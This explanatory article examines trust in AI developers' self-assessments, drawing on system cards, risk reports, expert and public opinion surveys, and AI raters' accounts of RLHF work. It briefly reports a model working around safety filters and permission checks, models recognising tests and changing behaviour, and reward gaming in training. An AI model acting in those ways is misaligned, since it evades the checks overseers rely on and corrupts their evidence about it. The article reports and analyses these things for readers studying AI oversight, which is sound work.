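# Trust in AI developers' assessments of their own systems, and why some people who build AI distrust it

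## What does it mean to trust a developer's assessment of its own AI system?

The companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) are the main source of evidence about how capable, reliable and safe it is. A few of them, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, train the most capable general-purpose systems, known as frontier models. They also run most of the tests on those systems, choose which results to publish, and decide when a system is safe enough to release. A developer's published judgement of its own system is a self-assessment. Regulators, customers and journalists rely on self-assessments because they usually have little other evidence.

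Some of the people who doubt developers' assessments of their own AI systems work with those systems, including contract workers who score a model's answers, engineers who use it to write software, and researchers at the companies that train it. One may think the system makes too many mistakes, another that it is becoming dangerous, and a third may think well of the system but badly of the company. Whether they are right to withhold trust depends on what they can see and on what it means to trust a company's assessment of its own work.

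### How a developer trains, tests and releases a model

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, generates text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word. *Trust and Trustworthiness in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Carson, Luong and Seifert, 2025) describes how a program learns to do this by working through millions of pages of human writing and picking up which words tend to appear together, so that "paper" is more likely near "pen" than near "shoe". This stage, called pretraining, produces a model that predicts text fluently but is not yet much use as an assistant. In post-training, the developer adjusts the model towards the behaviour it wants, partly by paying people to choose the better of two answers. Engineers save copies of the model during training, called snapshots, and test them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude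 Mythos 5.1 also describes testing a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, because testers learn little about how well a model could carry out a dangerous request if it refuses. Finally, the developer adds safeguards, such as filters that block requests for help with weapons, and releases the model. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while Mythos has looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is available only to vetted users.

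### What developers publish

Benchmark scores are the most familiar kind of self-assessment. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and developers often publish a new model's scores beside those of competing models. Anthropic mostly takes competitors' scores from their own publications or from public leaderboards, so one row of a table may combine results from several companies that each tested their own models.

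A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and known risks. The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long and includes some unfavorable results. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 gave both more right answers and more wrong answers than its predecessor on factual questions without reference material. The model also occasionally worked around safety filters or broken permission checks during use inside the company, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs that the company monitored.

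Other self-assessments are decisions, such as whether a model has reached a threshold in the company's safety framework, its written rules for which test results require which safeguards. A model reaches Anthropic's "CB-2" threshold if it could replace the scarce experts a team would otherwise need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. To help decide whether Mythos 5.1 had reached it, Anthropic had specialists plan attacks with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the threshold.

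That may well be right, but no single score settled it. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the next version's card, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the company about CB-2 but still calls such marginal rulings "a function of vibes". Nobody outside the company knows what higher score would have changed the answer. Mowshowitz rejects outright the ruling that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the threshold for automating research. Days earlier METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as three times. One of Anthropic's two stated reasons for the same ruling on Mythos 5.1 had been that it saw no sustained doubling.

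A risk report covers a company's models together instead of one release. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out ways the company's models could cause a catastrophe, what the company expects would prevent one, and where its own argument may fail. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Anthropic also raised its estimate of misalignment risk (the risk that a model acts against what its developers intend) from "very low" to "low", as reported in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

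Companies make looser claims in launch announcements and in executives' interviews and essays. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic credits the models with formalising the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours and with helping its engineers through "otherwise-infeasible" software migrations. Anyone who has the formal proof can check it with proof-checking software, but outsiders have to take the company's word about the migrations.

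### Why outsiders can seldom check

To check a self-assessment properly, outsiders would need access to the model at several stages of training, the test materials, the raw results, and some knowledge of how the company built the model. They rarely have these. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in-house. *Behold Mythos!* (2026), by the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the previous version's size, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. Carson and colleagues attribute such gaps to commercial secrecy and liability, since a company that published its training data could face copyright suits.

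Companies never release some of their models. Axios reported heavy use inside Anthropic of an unreleased "Model 2", which the company described as one of many exploratory versions it does not intend to release. The public depends on what the company chooses to write about such a model, and that account may be incomplete. In its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), Anthropic said it had removed passages that could help people misuse its models or that would reveal commercial secrets without enough public benefit.

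A few outsiders see more than the public does. METR could read everything removed from the pilot report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on five passages missing from the public version of a later report and on answers to more than two dozen questions. For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) had remote access to the model and some information from Anthropic, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that the August report's coverage ended a month before publication, and that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, could have asked for an external review but had not.

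Full access to a system would still leave hard problems, which affect its developer as much as anyone else. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice (quoted in Computer Weekly, *Second ever international AI safety report published*). According to the press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (AAP, 2026), some models can now tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly.

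Anthropic's filters against bioweapons requests failed to run on about 133 million chats with contractors over eleven months ending in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The reporter found this in Anthropic's own risk report, and it seems fair to credit the company for disclosing it. But it is hard to see how anyone outside the company could have discovered the lapse otherwise, or could now establish that there are no others.

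### Trust, trustworthiness and calibration

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, in the expectation that it will do something you consider important, whether or not you can monitor or control it. The last condition matters most for self-assessments, because someone who could rerun all of a developer's tests would have little need to trust the developer's account of them.

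Trustworthiness belongs to the other side of the relationship. Mayer and colleagues break it into three factors:

- Ability is skill within a particular domain. A company can be superb at training models and mediocre at estimating whether one of them would help a terrorist.
- Benevolence is the wish to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit in it.
- Integrity is adherence to principles which that person finds acceptable. A firm that consistently pursued profit at any cost would not qualify, unless the person accepted that principle.

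"An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust" describes ability, benevolence and integrity as factors that can vary independently, and a shortage of any one can undermine trust. It gives the example of a highly skilled mentor of known integrity who has no particular attachment to a junior colleague. The colleague might reasonably hesitate to confess a mistake, because the mentor may use the confession for the company's benefit. The paper also cites research from the 1950s in which people seemed less trustworthy when they had something to gain by lying. An AI developer plainly has something to gain from a good report on its own product. The report may still be true, but a reader needs some further reason to believe it.

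The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues against treating greater public trust as the goal, which suggests that AI developers shouldn't aim for it either. In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, a 2009 lecture, she says trust is valuable to those who give it only if they place it well. The clients of the fraudster Bernard Madoff trusted him and were wrong to. "More trust is not an intelligent aim in this life," she said in a TEDx talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?* People should aim to trust only the trustworthy. Disclosure doesn't automatically help them do this. O'Neill's example is the medical consent form, which patients sign without understanding and which protects the hospital better than it informs anyone. A 200-page system card carries the same risk. Few readers can tell whether a score of 0.81 on a virology test is alarming, so in practice most depend on the few who can.

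Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, call trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* trusted a faulty navigation system too much, leaving it in control for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Some paper-mill operators trusted too little and rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. On this view, doubting an unreliable system is good calibration. Lee and See also distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour. People may use a tool they distrust because they have no alternative, so heavy use is weak evidence of trust.

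### Three kinds of doubt

Trusting a developer's assessment of its own AI system means trusting both the system and the people vouching for it. Doubts about the assessment therefore come in three kinds, which are easy to confuse. Reliability doubt is the belief that a system's outputs are too often wrong to use unchecked. Safety doubt is the belief that a system could cause serious harm, through misuse or because nobody can control it. Company distrust is the belief that a developer will not act responsibly or report candidly, whatever its system can do.

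Doubts about a model's reliability can be a reason to worry less about its safety. Anthropic argued that Mythos 5.1 fell short of the CB-2 threshold partly because the model made errors that take real expertise to catch, including dose figures that turned out to be guesses. Such errors make the model less useful to someone seeking help with a weapon. People can also doubt a model's safety while trusting its developer. When Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk, the readers who believed it had the most reason to worry. Distrust of a company doesn't require any view of the technology, and someone who thinks chatbots are harmless may still expect the people who sell them to exaggerate.

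Suppose an engineer at an AI company uses the company's model every working day. The engineer reads and tests everything it writes, expects the models to improve quickly, and thinks the company releases them too early. Three surveys with one question each would classify this engineer in three different ways. Asked whether AI will be far more capable in five years, the engineer would say yes and be counted as an enthusiast. Asked about trusting the accuracy of what AI tools produce, the engineer would say no and be counted as a sceptic. Asked about trusting AI companies to decide when a system is ready for release, the engineer would also say no and be counted as a critic of the industry.

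The three answers are consistent unless each is read as a measure of a single attitude, for or against AI. None of them shows whether the engineer has doubts about safety, since "too early" might just mean "with bugs". O'Neill makes a similar complaint about polls on the professions. In 2007, 90% of British respondents told Ipsos MORI that they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth, and 18% said the same of journalists. Such polls record one attitude to a whole class of people, but in practice people need to judge particular claims.

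### Who counts as an insider, and what each kind can see

An insider is anyone whose work gives them direct knowledge of how an AI system is made or how it behaves before release. This includes people with very different views of the process.

AI raters score or correct a model's outputs, usually on contract. Anthropic uses raters from outside platforms to choose between answers, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour. Raters encounter failures that customers never see, but they generally do not learn what the developer does with their ratings or how much the finished model improves on the answers they rated.

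Software engineers who use AI tools can check the results by testing the code. Most of them work for AI developers' customers and know only the released product, so they are insiders only in a loose sense. Engineers employed by a developer may also use models that the public cannot. Neither group necessarily knows anything about the safety evaluations.

Researchers at the leading laboratories are closest to the evidence. They may work with snapshots of a model taken during training and versions without safeguards, and Anthropic let its technical employees read the passages it cut from its pilot risk report. But a researcher may know one team's work well and a rival company's hardly at all, and confidentiality rules can limit what they can say publicly. These researchers are also self-selected, since most people who join such a company have already decided that its work is worth doing, and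 some of the most worried have presumably left.

Executives have the broadest information, including about unreleased models, finances and the release decision, though they receive much of it in summary. They also have the most to gain from a favourable assessment.

Surveys of "AI experts" often include many academics. They know the methods and can test a released model, but they usually lack access to its training data and the developer's internal test results. Unless they have worked with a developer, their confidence or doubt about a company's unpublished evidence is informed guesswork.

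## Who is more sceptical of AI and AI companies, the public or the experts?

Surveys in the United States mostly find that the public is more sceptical of AI than experts are. People who work on AI expect more good from it than the public does, and staff at one leading developer, Anthropic, expect it to become far more capable than most Americans do. But experts and the public give nearly the same answers when asked whether companies will handle AI responsibly, and experts worry at least as much as everyone else about people getting false information from it. The results also depend on whom the pollster counted as an expert.

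### Experts expect more good from AI

The closest comparison comes from *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), a report by the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation funded mainly by a charity, the Pew Charitable Trusts. Pew asked 5,410 US adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October of that year many of the same questions. The figures below come from that report and one of its chapters, *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (2025).

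| Answer | US adults | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 11% | 47% |
| More concerned than excited | 51% | 15% |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm them personally | 24% | 76% |
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| Extremely or very concerned about AI eliminating jobs | 56% | 25% |
| Extremely or very concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% |
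| Extremely or very concerned about bias in AI's decisions | 55% | 55% |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively | 62% | 53% |
| Little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% | 55% |

Experts lead the public by 36 points on excitement about AI. Self-interest may explain some of that gap, since AI researchers can expect grants and salaries from the technology's growth whatever it does to other people. The question about personal benefit, where experts lead by 52 points, is especially open to this objection. Pew's question about the country as a whole partly avoids it, and experts still lead there by 39 points, so personal gain probably explains only part of the difference.

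A third of adults were also unsure whether AI would help or harm them, compared with 9% of experts. In both groups, 38% felt excitement and concern equally. About half of Americans leaned towards concern and most of the rest had mixed feelings, so the 11% figure does not mean that nearly nine in ten disliked AI.

These are all questions about whether AI will do good, so they bear only indirectly on whether people trust developers' self-assessments.

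### Whom Pew counted as an expert

Pew's researchers listed the authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences held in 2023 and 2024, looked for the email addresses of those living in the United States, and surveyed people who confirmed that their work or research related to AI. The conferences covered business, policy, social science and ethics as well as technical research, so a philosopher who had presented a paper on algorithmic bias could qualify. The survey excluded most of the contract workers who rate models' answers, as well as engineers who had never published or presented, even if they had spent years training frontier models.

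Most of the experts Pew surveyed probably worked at universities, though some surely were industry insiders. Among university experts, 60% lacked confidence in companies, compared with 39% of those at private businesses. The overall figure of 55% is much closer to the university figure, which is hard to explain unless academics greatly outnumbered company employees in the sample. Pew had too few experts in government, at nonprofits and in self-employment to report their results separately. The makeup of the sample is easy to overlook when the results are retold. For example, the summary of a September 2025 interview that Wiblin, a podcast host, recorded with Eileen Yam, Pew's director of science and society research, describes a "night and day" gap between the public's perception and the optimism of "AI insiders".

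The expert sample was also skewed towards men. Among the experts, 53% of men but only 30% of women were more excited than concerned, and the overall figure of 47% implies that roughly three-quarters of those who answered were men. This imbalance explains only a small part of the gap between the experts and the public. A sample with equal numbers of men and women would have put the experts at just over 40%, still far above the public's 11%. Women among the experts were also about four times as likely to be more excited than concerned as women in the general public (30% against 7%).

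Pew adjusted its results for the public to match the US population. It could not do the same for the experts because nobody has reliable figures on AI experts as a whole, so the expert percentages describe only the people who responded. Some of the experts' enthusiasm presumably led them into the field, as with researchers who choose to join an AI company. They may still be right, since studying a technology closely might also be a good reason to become optimistic about it, but the survey cannot show how much of their optimism came from what they learned and how much came before.

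A more serious limitation is that the experts answered in 2024, before anyone had used the models that companies sell now. They may since have become more impressed, more frightened or both, and we cannot tell which from the Pew data.

### Experts worry just as much about inaccurate information

The experts were enthusiastic about AI, but seven in ten were extremely or very concerned about people getting inaccurate information from it, four percentage points more than among the public. That difference is too small to make much of, given an unrepresentative sample of about a thousand experts. The two groups were similarly concerned about accuracy despite the enormous gap in their excitement about AI.

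That fits the idea of reliability doubt only loosely. The question is about "people" getting inaccurate information, so a respondent could be thinking of a chatbot's mistakes, other users who fail to check its answers, or somebody who uses AI to spread lies on purpose. One expert interviewed by Pew was mainly worried about the last, because AI lets people produce misinformation on a much larger scale. An expert could think a particular model was quite accurate and still be very worried about all three.

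Few people in either group also expected AI to benefit elections or news. Only about one in ten experts, and a similar share of the public, expected a positive effect on elections. About two-thirds of experts were highly concerned about people using AI to impersonate others, and six in ten about the misuse of data. The public was even more worried about both.

The public was also more than twice as likely as experts to be highly concerned about job losses, and 57% of adults were highly concerned that AI would weaken connections between people, compared with 37% of experts. It seems plausible that experts take the risk to jobs less seriously because they are less afraid of losing their own, though they may also have better reasons to think that new work will appear. Pew's numbers are consistent with either explanation.

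### Neither group has much confidence in companies

The closest measure in the Pew surveys to trust in developers' assessments is confidence that US companies will develop and use AI responsibly. A majority of both the public and the experts lacked that confidence, and the two groups were only four points apart. Of all the surveys' findings, this one gives the least support to the idea that experts are trusting and the public is distrustful.

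The gap between university and industry experts was far bigger. University experts were about as doubtful as the public (60% against 59%), while experts at private companies were much less so (39%). This may be because people in industry have seen how companies make decisions and found it reassuring. It may also be because people who distrust companies avoid working for them, or because employees find it uncomfortable to think badly of their employers.

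General trustfulness is a less likely explanation for company experts' greater confidence in companies. McClain and colleagues found that university and company experts held similar views of the government's ability to regulate AI effectively. If company experts were simply more trusting, they would presumably have trusted the government more too.

Even so, nearly four in ten of the company experts lacked confidence in companies. But Pew asked about "U.S. companies" in general, and about using AI as well as developing it. Someone who lacked confidence might have been thinking of a bank that turns down loans by algorithm, and might have thought well of OpenAI or Anthropic. The experts' private employers were not necessarily AI developers either. These figures therefore do not show how many researchers at AI laboratories distrust their own employer.

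Experts and the public also wanted similar things done about AI. Most people in each group worried more that the US government would regulate AI too little than too much, and slightly more than half of each group wanted more control over how AI was used in their own lives. But majorities of both also doubted that the government could regulate AI effectively, so people who distrusted companies did not necessarily trust the government to regulate them.

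### Who should make the decisions?

Anthropic (2026) paid for a much larger survey, the first in its Anthropic Public Record series. In November and December 2025, YouGov questioned 51,993 members of its online panel aged 16 and over, using quotas in every state and adjusting the results to match the US population. Only 15% of respondents said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. The figure was 19% for state and local governments, 20% each for the federal government and international bodies, and 43% for independent experts.

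The two surveys' questions differ too much for the apparent sharp fall in trust in companies since Pew's survey to show a trend. Pew asked about confidence that companies would behave responsibly, while Anthropic asked whom people trusted to make decisions. Someone might expect a company to behave responsibly and still not want it to make the decisions. Anthropic's question is arguably closer to trust as Mayer, Davis and Schoorman define it, because handing over a decision leaves a person vulnerable to whoever makes it.

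While 15% of respondents trusted AI companies, the other 85% did not all distrust them, because Anthropic's percentages include people who answered "don't know" or skipped the question. Trust in the federal government was only slightly higher, at 20%. Independent experts were the only group that respondents clearly trusted more than companies, though fewer than half trusted them.

This preference complicates the contrast between the public and the experts, because the people the public most trusts to make decisions about AI seem to share its doubts about the industry. In Pew's sample, university researchers most resemble independent experts, and six in ten of them lacked confidence in companies.

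Anthropic paid for this survey, but bias in its favour seems less likely because the result is embarrassing for the whole AI industry. The large sample and established pollster also give some reassurance, and the national margin of error is 0.6 percentage points. That margin covers only random sampling error, not differences between people who join online panels and people who don't, and Anthropic still chose the questions and the lists of possible answers.

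Those choices could matter for the policy questions. When Anthropic asked what would best ensure that AI develops in humanity's interest, 47% of respondents put legal liability for AI companies among their top three answers, and 44% chose putting safety ahead of growth. Independent watchdogs with real power got 29%, and slowing development for safety got 27%. In the same announcement, Anthropic promotes its own proposals for mandatory independent safety testing and for government authority to block dangerous releases. There is no sign that the company tilted the questions towards these proposals, but it would be good for a pollster with no stake in the matter to repeat them.

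### Public opinion has stayed wary

More recent polls show no swing towards enthusiasm among the public. In October 2026 the news site Axios and the polling company CivicScience surveyed more than 7,300 US adults for an index of feeling about AI. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports an overall score of 42 out of 100, meaning that sentiment was more negative than positive. The index combines reactions to six statements, and respondents were much more likely to believe that AI would make the economy grow than that it would create jobs.

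A single score can hide that combination of answers. Someone who expects AI to bring rapid growth and put people out of work evidently thinks that the technology works. The Anthropic Public Record found much the same attitude. When rating today's AI on various workplace tasks, 75% of respondents said it was as good as or better than humans at research, and 44% said the same of service and support, the lowest-rated task. Yet on most tasks a majority wanted no AI involved in their own jobs. Americans seem to be less sceptical of AI's abilities than of how it will affect them.

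The public is also using AI more. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports on a May 2026 poll by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, in which 65% of adults had used a large language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. Most respondents were broadly positive about their own use of AI, but 69% thought it would weaken bonds between people, and 64% agreed that it would undermine people's sense of purpose by replacing them in most tasks. The report is inconsistent about whether its sample was all US adults or only those who use language models, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

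Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance applies to whole populations as well as to individual machine operators, so Americans' growing use of AI does not necessarily mean they trust it more. In Anthropic's data, the people who used AI most were less worried about it and trusted companies more, but they wanted the government involved about as much as everyone else did.

Much of the distrust in the Elon poll was directed at other people. Half of respondents were not confident that most people would use AI appropriately and effectively, and 55% were not confident that people would keep their ability to think critically. A more accurate model would do little to settle these doubts. It might even make them worse, since people have less reason to think for themselves when AI is usually right.

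The public's worries also differ from those of the researchers who fear losing control of AI. In the Anthropic Public Record, the most common concerns were job losses (64%), people becoming unable to think for themselves (56%) and misinformation (52%). Respondents mentioned criminal use, surveillance and terrorism more often than AI "going rogue". The summary of the Wiblin interview, by contrast, lists the belief that AI is fundamentally uncontrollable among the main fears driving public concern. The two accounts could both be accurate if people given a list of 20 possible harms tick the ones they can picture most easily, but still say that AI is out of control when asked about it directly.

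All of these polls are American, and it would be risky to assume that people in other countries feel the same way.

### Anthropic's staff expect far more of AI than the public does

Most of Pew's experts worked outside the leading laboratories. The best evidence on the views of people inside one is *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in October. In August 2026, the company polled 1,334 of its own staff, and the polling firm Morning Consult asked 10,980 US adults mostly the same questions.

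The biggest differences were about the future. Among staff, 91% said AI would be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. On average, staff expected AI to be able to do 75% of their work, while workers expected 28%. These questions were about what would be technically possible, whether or not anyone used AI that way.

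Park (2026) notes in *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, a detailed Korean summary of the report, that the two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do but disagreed about how fast it would improve.

The report also estimates the economic growth in 2030 implied by each person's beliefs. The researchers used an economic model that took in each person's answers about AI's abilities, how widely people would adopt it, how independently it would work, how much time it would save, and how easily displaced workers would find new jobs. The median result was 5.4% a year for the public and 17.1% for staff. At the staff's rate, the US economy would double in less than five years. Different beliefs about how much time AI saves contributed most to the gap between the two groups. The survey did not ask respondents to forecast growth, so they may not believe these figures themselves.

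Several features of the survey affect the comparison:

- The public sample came from an online panel that people had chosen to join, so it left out adults who don't use the internet. The authors adjusted it for age, education, income and other characteristics, but they acknowledge that this may not remove every difference.
- Members of the public could answer "don't know", and between 12% and 21% did so, depending on the question. The authors left these people out of the percentages. If they had kept them in, the public's 39% on Nobel-level discoveries would have been somewhere between 31% and 34%.
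- Staff had no "don't know" option, though they could skip questions. The internal poll covered every department, so it included people who do no technical work, and Anthropic did not weight the answers.
- When Morning Consult repeated the survey in September, the share of the public expecting Nobel-level discoveries by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44%. Five points is more than chance alone would normally produce in samples this large. The growth estimate barely moved.

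None of this comes close to closing a gap of about 50 points. It is harder to decide who is more likely to be right. The staff clearly have more experience with AI. *How AI Is Reshaping Work* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026), a newsletter article about this report and a companion study of employment at Anthropic, reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code merged into the company's main repository. By August 2026, AI agents inside the company were logging six times as many working hours as its employees. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of Anthropic's staff and 26% of the public said that it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less.

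Sacher and colleagues think that differences in experience explain much of the disagreement, and the figures on time saved fit this explanation. But an AI company does an unusual amount of programming, which current models are very good at, so its staff could be generalising from a favourable case. They are also self-selected, and many of them probably stand to gain if the company succeeds. Members of the public, meanwhile, may be judging AI's future from free chatbots. Even if the two groups agreed about what AI can do now, they could still disagree about how quickly it will improve.

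### High expectations are not the same as trust

When staff predict that AI will be able to make Nobel-level discoveries, they are judging its ability, which is only one of the three things that make someone trustworthy in Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's account. Their prediction doesn't show that they trust their employer, because it doesn't cover whether the system will do what people want or whether the company will report honestly when it doesn't.

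High expectations of AI can make people more alarmed about it. An employee who is sure that AI will be capable of Nobel-level work by 2030 has more reason to worry about the company's safeguards than someone who thinks AI is overhyped.

The surveys contain milder versions of the same pattern. In Pew's data, 51% of experts but only 19% of the public thought AI would do a better job than people of driving passengers around. Experts were also much more likely to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs for truck drivers (62% against 33%), even though they were less worried about jobs in general. Here, the group with the higher opinion of the technology had the darker forecast. Similarly, Sacher and colleagues found that among both staff and US workers, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. The link was about equally strong in both groups.

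Expectations and acceptance are somewhat related, though. In the Anthropic Public Record, people were most willing to have AI's help with the tasks they thought it did well. So a more capable model probably wins some trust, at least in the narrow sense that people will let it do more for them. But nearly half of the respondents wanted no AI involvement in their own work even for research and data analysis, two of the tasks at which they rated it highest.

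Sacher and colleagues' survey covered AI's capabilities, adoption, independence, time savings and the prospects of displaced workers, but not whether the staff trust Anthropic to judge its own models. The 91% could therefore include both employees who think the company's safety tests are excellent and employees who think they are hopeless.

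## Why do some of the workers who rate AI answers tell their families not to use it?

Pew's survey of AI experts left out most of the contract workers who rate chatbots' answers, and Anthropic's poll covered only its own staff. The best-known account of these raters' views is *Meet the AI workers who tell their friends and family to stay away from AI*, which the journalist Varsha Bansal wrote for the Guardian in November 2025. Bansal spoke to a dozen raters who had worked on Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok and other models. Some avoided generative AI and urged the people close to them to do the same, while others only advised caution. They had seen how companies check AI's answers and thought the checking was poor.

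One of them, Krista Pawloski, doesn't let her teenage daughter use ChatGPT. Pawloski finds work through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. She once nearly labelled a tweet as harmless because she didn't recognise a racial slur in it. She looked the word up in time, but then wondered how many similar mistakes she had made without noticing.

### What the raters complain about

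Many of the complaints are about time. Bansal had heard the same complaint from ten current and former workers at GlobalLogic, a contractor that supplies raters to Google, for an earlier article in September 2025. The sociologist Antonio Casilli reprinted that article in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*. One rater's limit for reading, fact-checking and rating an answer of about 500 words fell from 30 minutes to 15. The problem seems to be common. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study by AWU-CWA, a union of Google workers, and the advocacy group TechEquity, surveyed 160 American data workers between April and July 2025. More than half of those with a target time for each task said it was often too short to do the task accurately.

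Raters also described their instructions as vague. A GlobalLogic worker said the guidelines changed too quickly for anyone to apply them consistently. In the union's survey, 46% of workers said that at least several times a week they were given tasks they hadn't been adequately trained for. But some of the changes that alarmed raters may have been deliberate. Rachael Sawyer, who rates Gemini's answers, noticed in 2025 that the model could now repeat a racial slur if the user had typed it first. Google said its hate speech policy had not changed, although it had recently added an exception for uses with substantial public benefit. A rater who sees a new rule but not the reason for it could easily take it for carelessness.

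Medical questions worried several raters. One who evaluates Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, told Bansal about having to judge medical answers without medical training and about colleagues who approved such answers uncritically. Until December 2024, GlobalLogic's raters could skip questions that needed expertise they lacked. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* describes a new rule requiring them to rate the parts they understood and add a note. Google replied that raters without the relevant expertise could still give useful feedback on things like formatting. That is reasonable as long as whoever uses the rating reads the note.

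One case in the union's study shows how hard this work is, although the study presents it as an example of AI's mistakes. A rater was alarmed that a model had recommended ginkgo for tardive dyskinesia, a movement disorder, and called the advice "completely false". But in 2013 the American Academy of Neurology concluded that ginkgo extract probably helps with that condition. The rater's criticism was therefore too strong, although the model may also have overstated ginkgo's benefits.

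Other raters felt that nobody listened to them. One reported that Gemini would not answer questions about the history of the Palestinian people but wrote at length about the history of Israel, and said that nobody at Google seemed to care. This rater may not have heard what came of the report, since contractors rarely do. Raters also complained that chatbots state false things with complete confidence, which makes the errors hard to spot for anyone who isn't checking.

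Google replied that ratings are one of many data points it uses to measure how well its systems work, and that they do not directly affect its algorithms or models. Amazon said that Mechanical Turk workers can read a task's details before choosing whether to accept it, and that the businesses posting the tasks set the time, pay and instructions. In their replies, neither company directly disputed what the raters said about their working conditions. Google's reply leaves it unclear how much a bad rating matters.

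### How a rating can change a model

Developers use ratings either to train a model or to measure it. "We had no idea where it was going," a GlobalLogic worker told Bansal. Training with ratings usually works like this:

1. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) points out that developers often keep only the winner and the loser and discard how much better the winner was.
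2. The developer uses many of these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, which reads an answer and returns a single number. Training adjusts the reward model until the answers that raters chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected.
3. The language model writes new answers and the reward model scores them. The training software then adjusts the language model so that it becomes more likely to write high-scoring answers.

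Raters don't need to see the answers in the third step. If raters consistently preferred confident answers to correct ones, the reward model would apply that preference to a huge number of unchecked answers. The language model may also find unintended ways to score well, which is known as reward gaming.

*Gemma* (2024), Google's report on a family of small models, describes both uses of ratings. Google trained a reward model on raters' choices between pairs of answers. Separately, it had people compare the finished Gemma models with a competitor, Mistral 7B, on about 1,000 prompts. The larger Gemma model had a win rate of 61.2% and the smaller one 45%. A careless rating in that comparison would have made Google's estimate of Gemma's quality slightly less accurate without directly changing Gemma, though it could have had an indirect effect if Google had used the result to decide what to fix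 or release.

Google's statement that ratings don't directly affect its models is therefore hard to interpret. *Gemini* (2023), Google's report on the first Gemini models, describes training a reward model on human raters' preferences. Perhaps GlobalLogic's raters only measure how well the models perform, and other people supply the training data. But one GlobalLogic worker, Rebecca Jackson-Artis, described entering information into a model, including chemotherapy options for bladder cancer, which doesn't sound like pure measurement. Or perhaps Google says "directly" because the ratings train a reward model, which is then used to train the chatbot.

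Human ratings probably also matter less than they used to. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes relying more on the model itself for quality control and on "verifiable rewards", which a computer can check automatically, for example by running code. A hurried rater can't do much damage there. But human feedback was very important to the models that made chatbots popular. In AI Now Institute's *America Already Has an AI Underclass*, the researcher Sasha Luccioni calls it the "single most impactful change" behind the quality of models such as GPT-4.

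### When "garbage in, garbage out" holds

One of the Google raters in Bansal's November article described the training data as "garbage in, garbage out." Whether that description fits depends on what kind of mistakes the raters make.

Suppose five raters judge which of two answers is correct, and the developer goes with the majority. If each rater is right 80% of the time and they err independently, the majority is right about 94% of the time, so the combined result can be good even when individual ratings are fairly bad. But if each rater is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 32% of the time, which is worse than a single rater. Adding raters lowers accuracy further, to about 2% with 101 of them.

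Raters can do worse than chance when the wrong answer sounds better than the right one, which is most likely on subjects they don't know. Suppose raters are right 85% of the time on everyday questions and 40% of the time on specialist ones, and one question in ten is specialist. A panel of five deciding by majority vote would still be right about 91% of the time overall, but roughly three-quarters of its mistakes would be on the specialist questions. A developer that looked only at the overall figure would think the ratings were reliable.

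Reward models behave in much the same way without anyone counting votes. Gemma's reward model uses the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the gap between two answers' scores determines how likely a rater is to prefer one to the other:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

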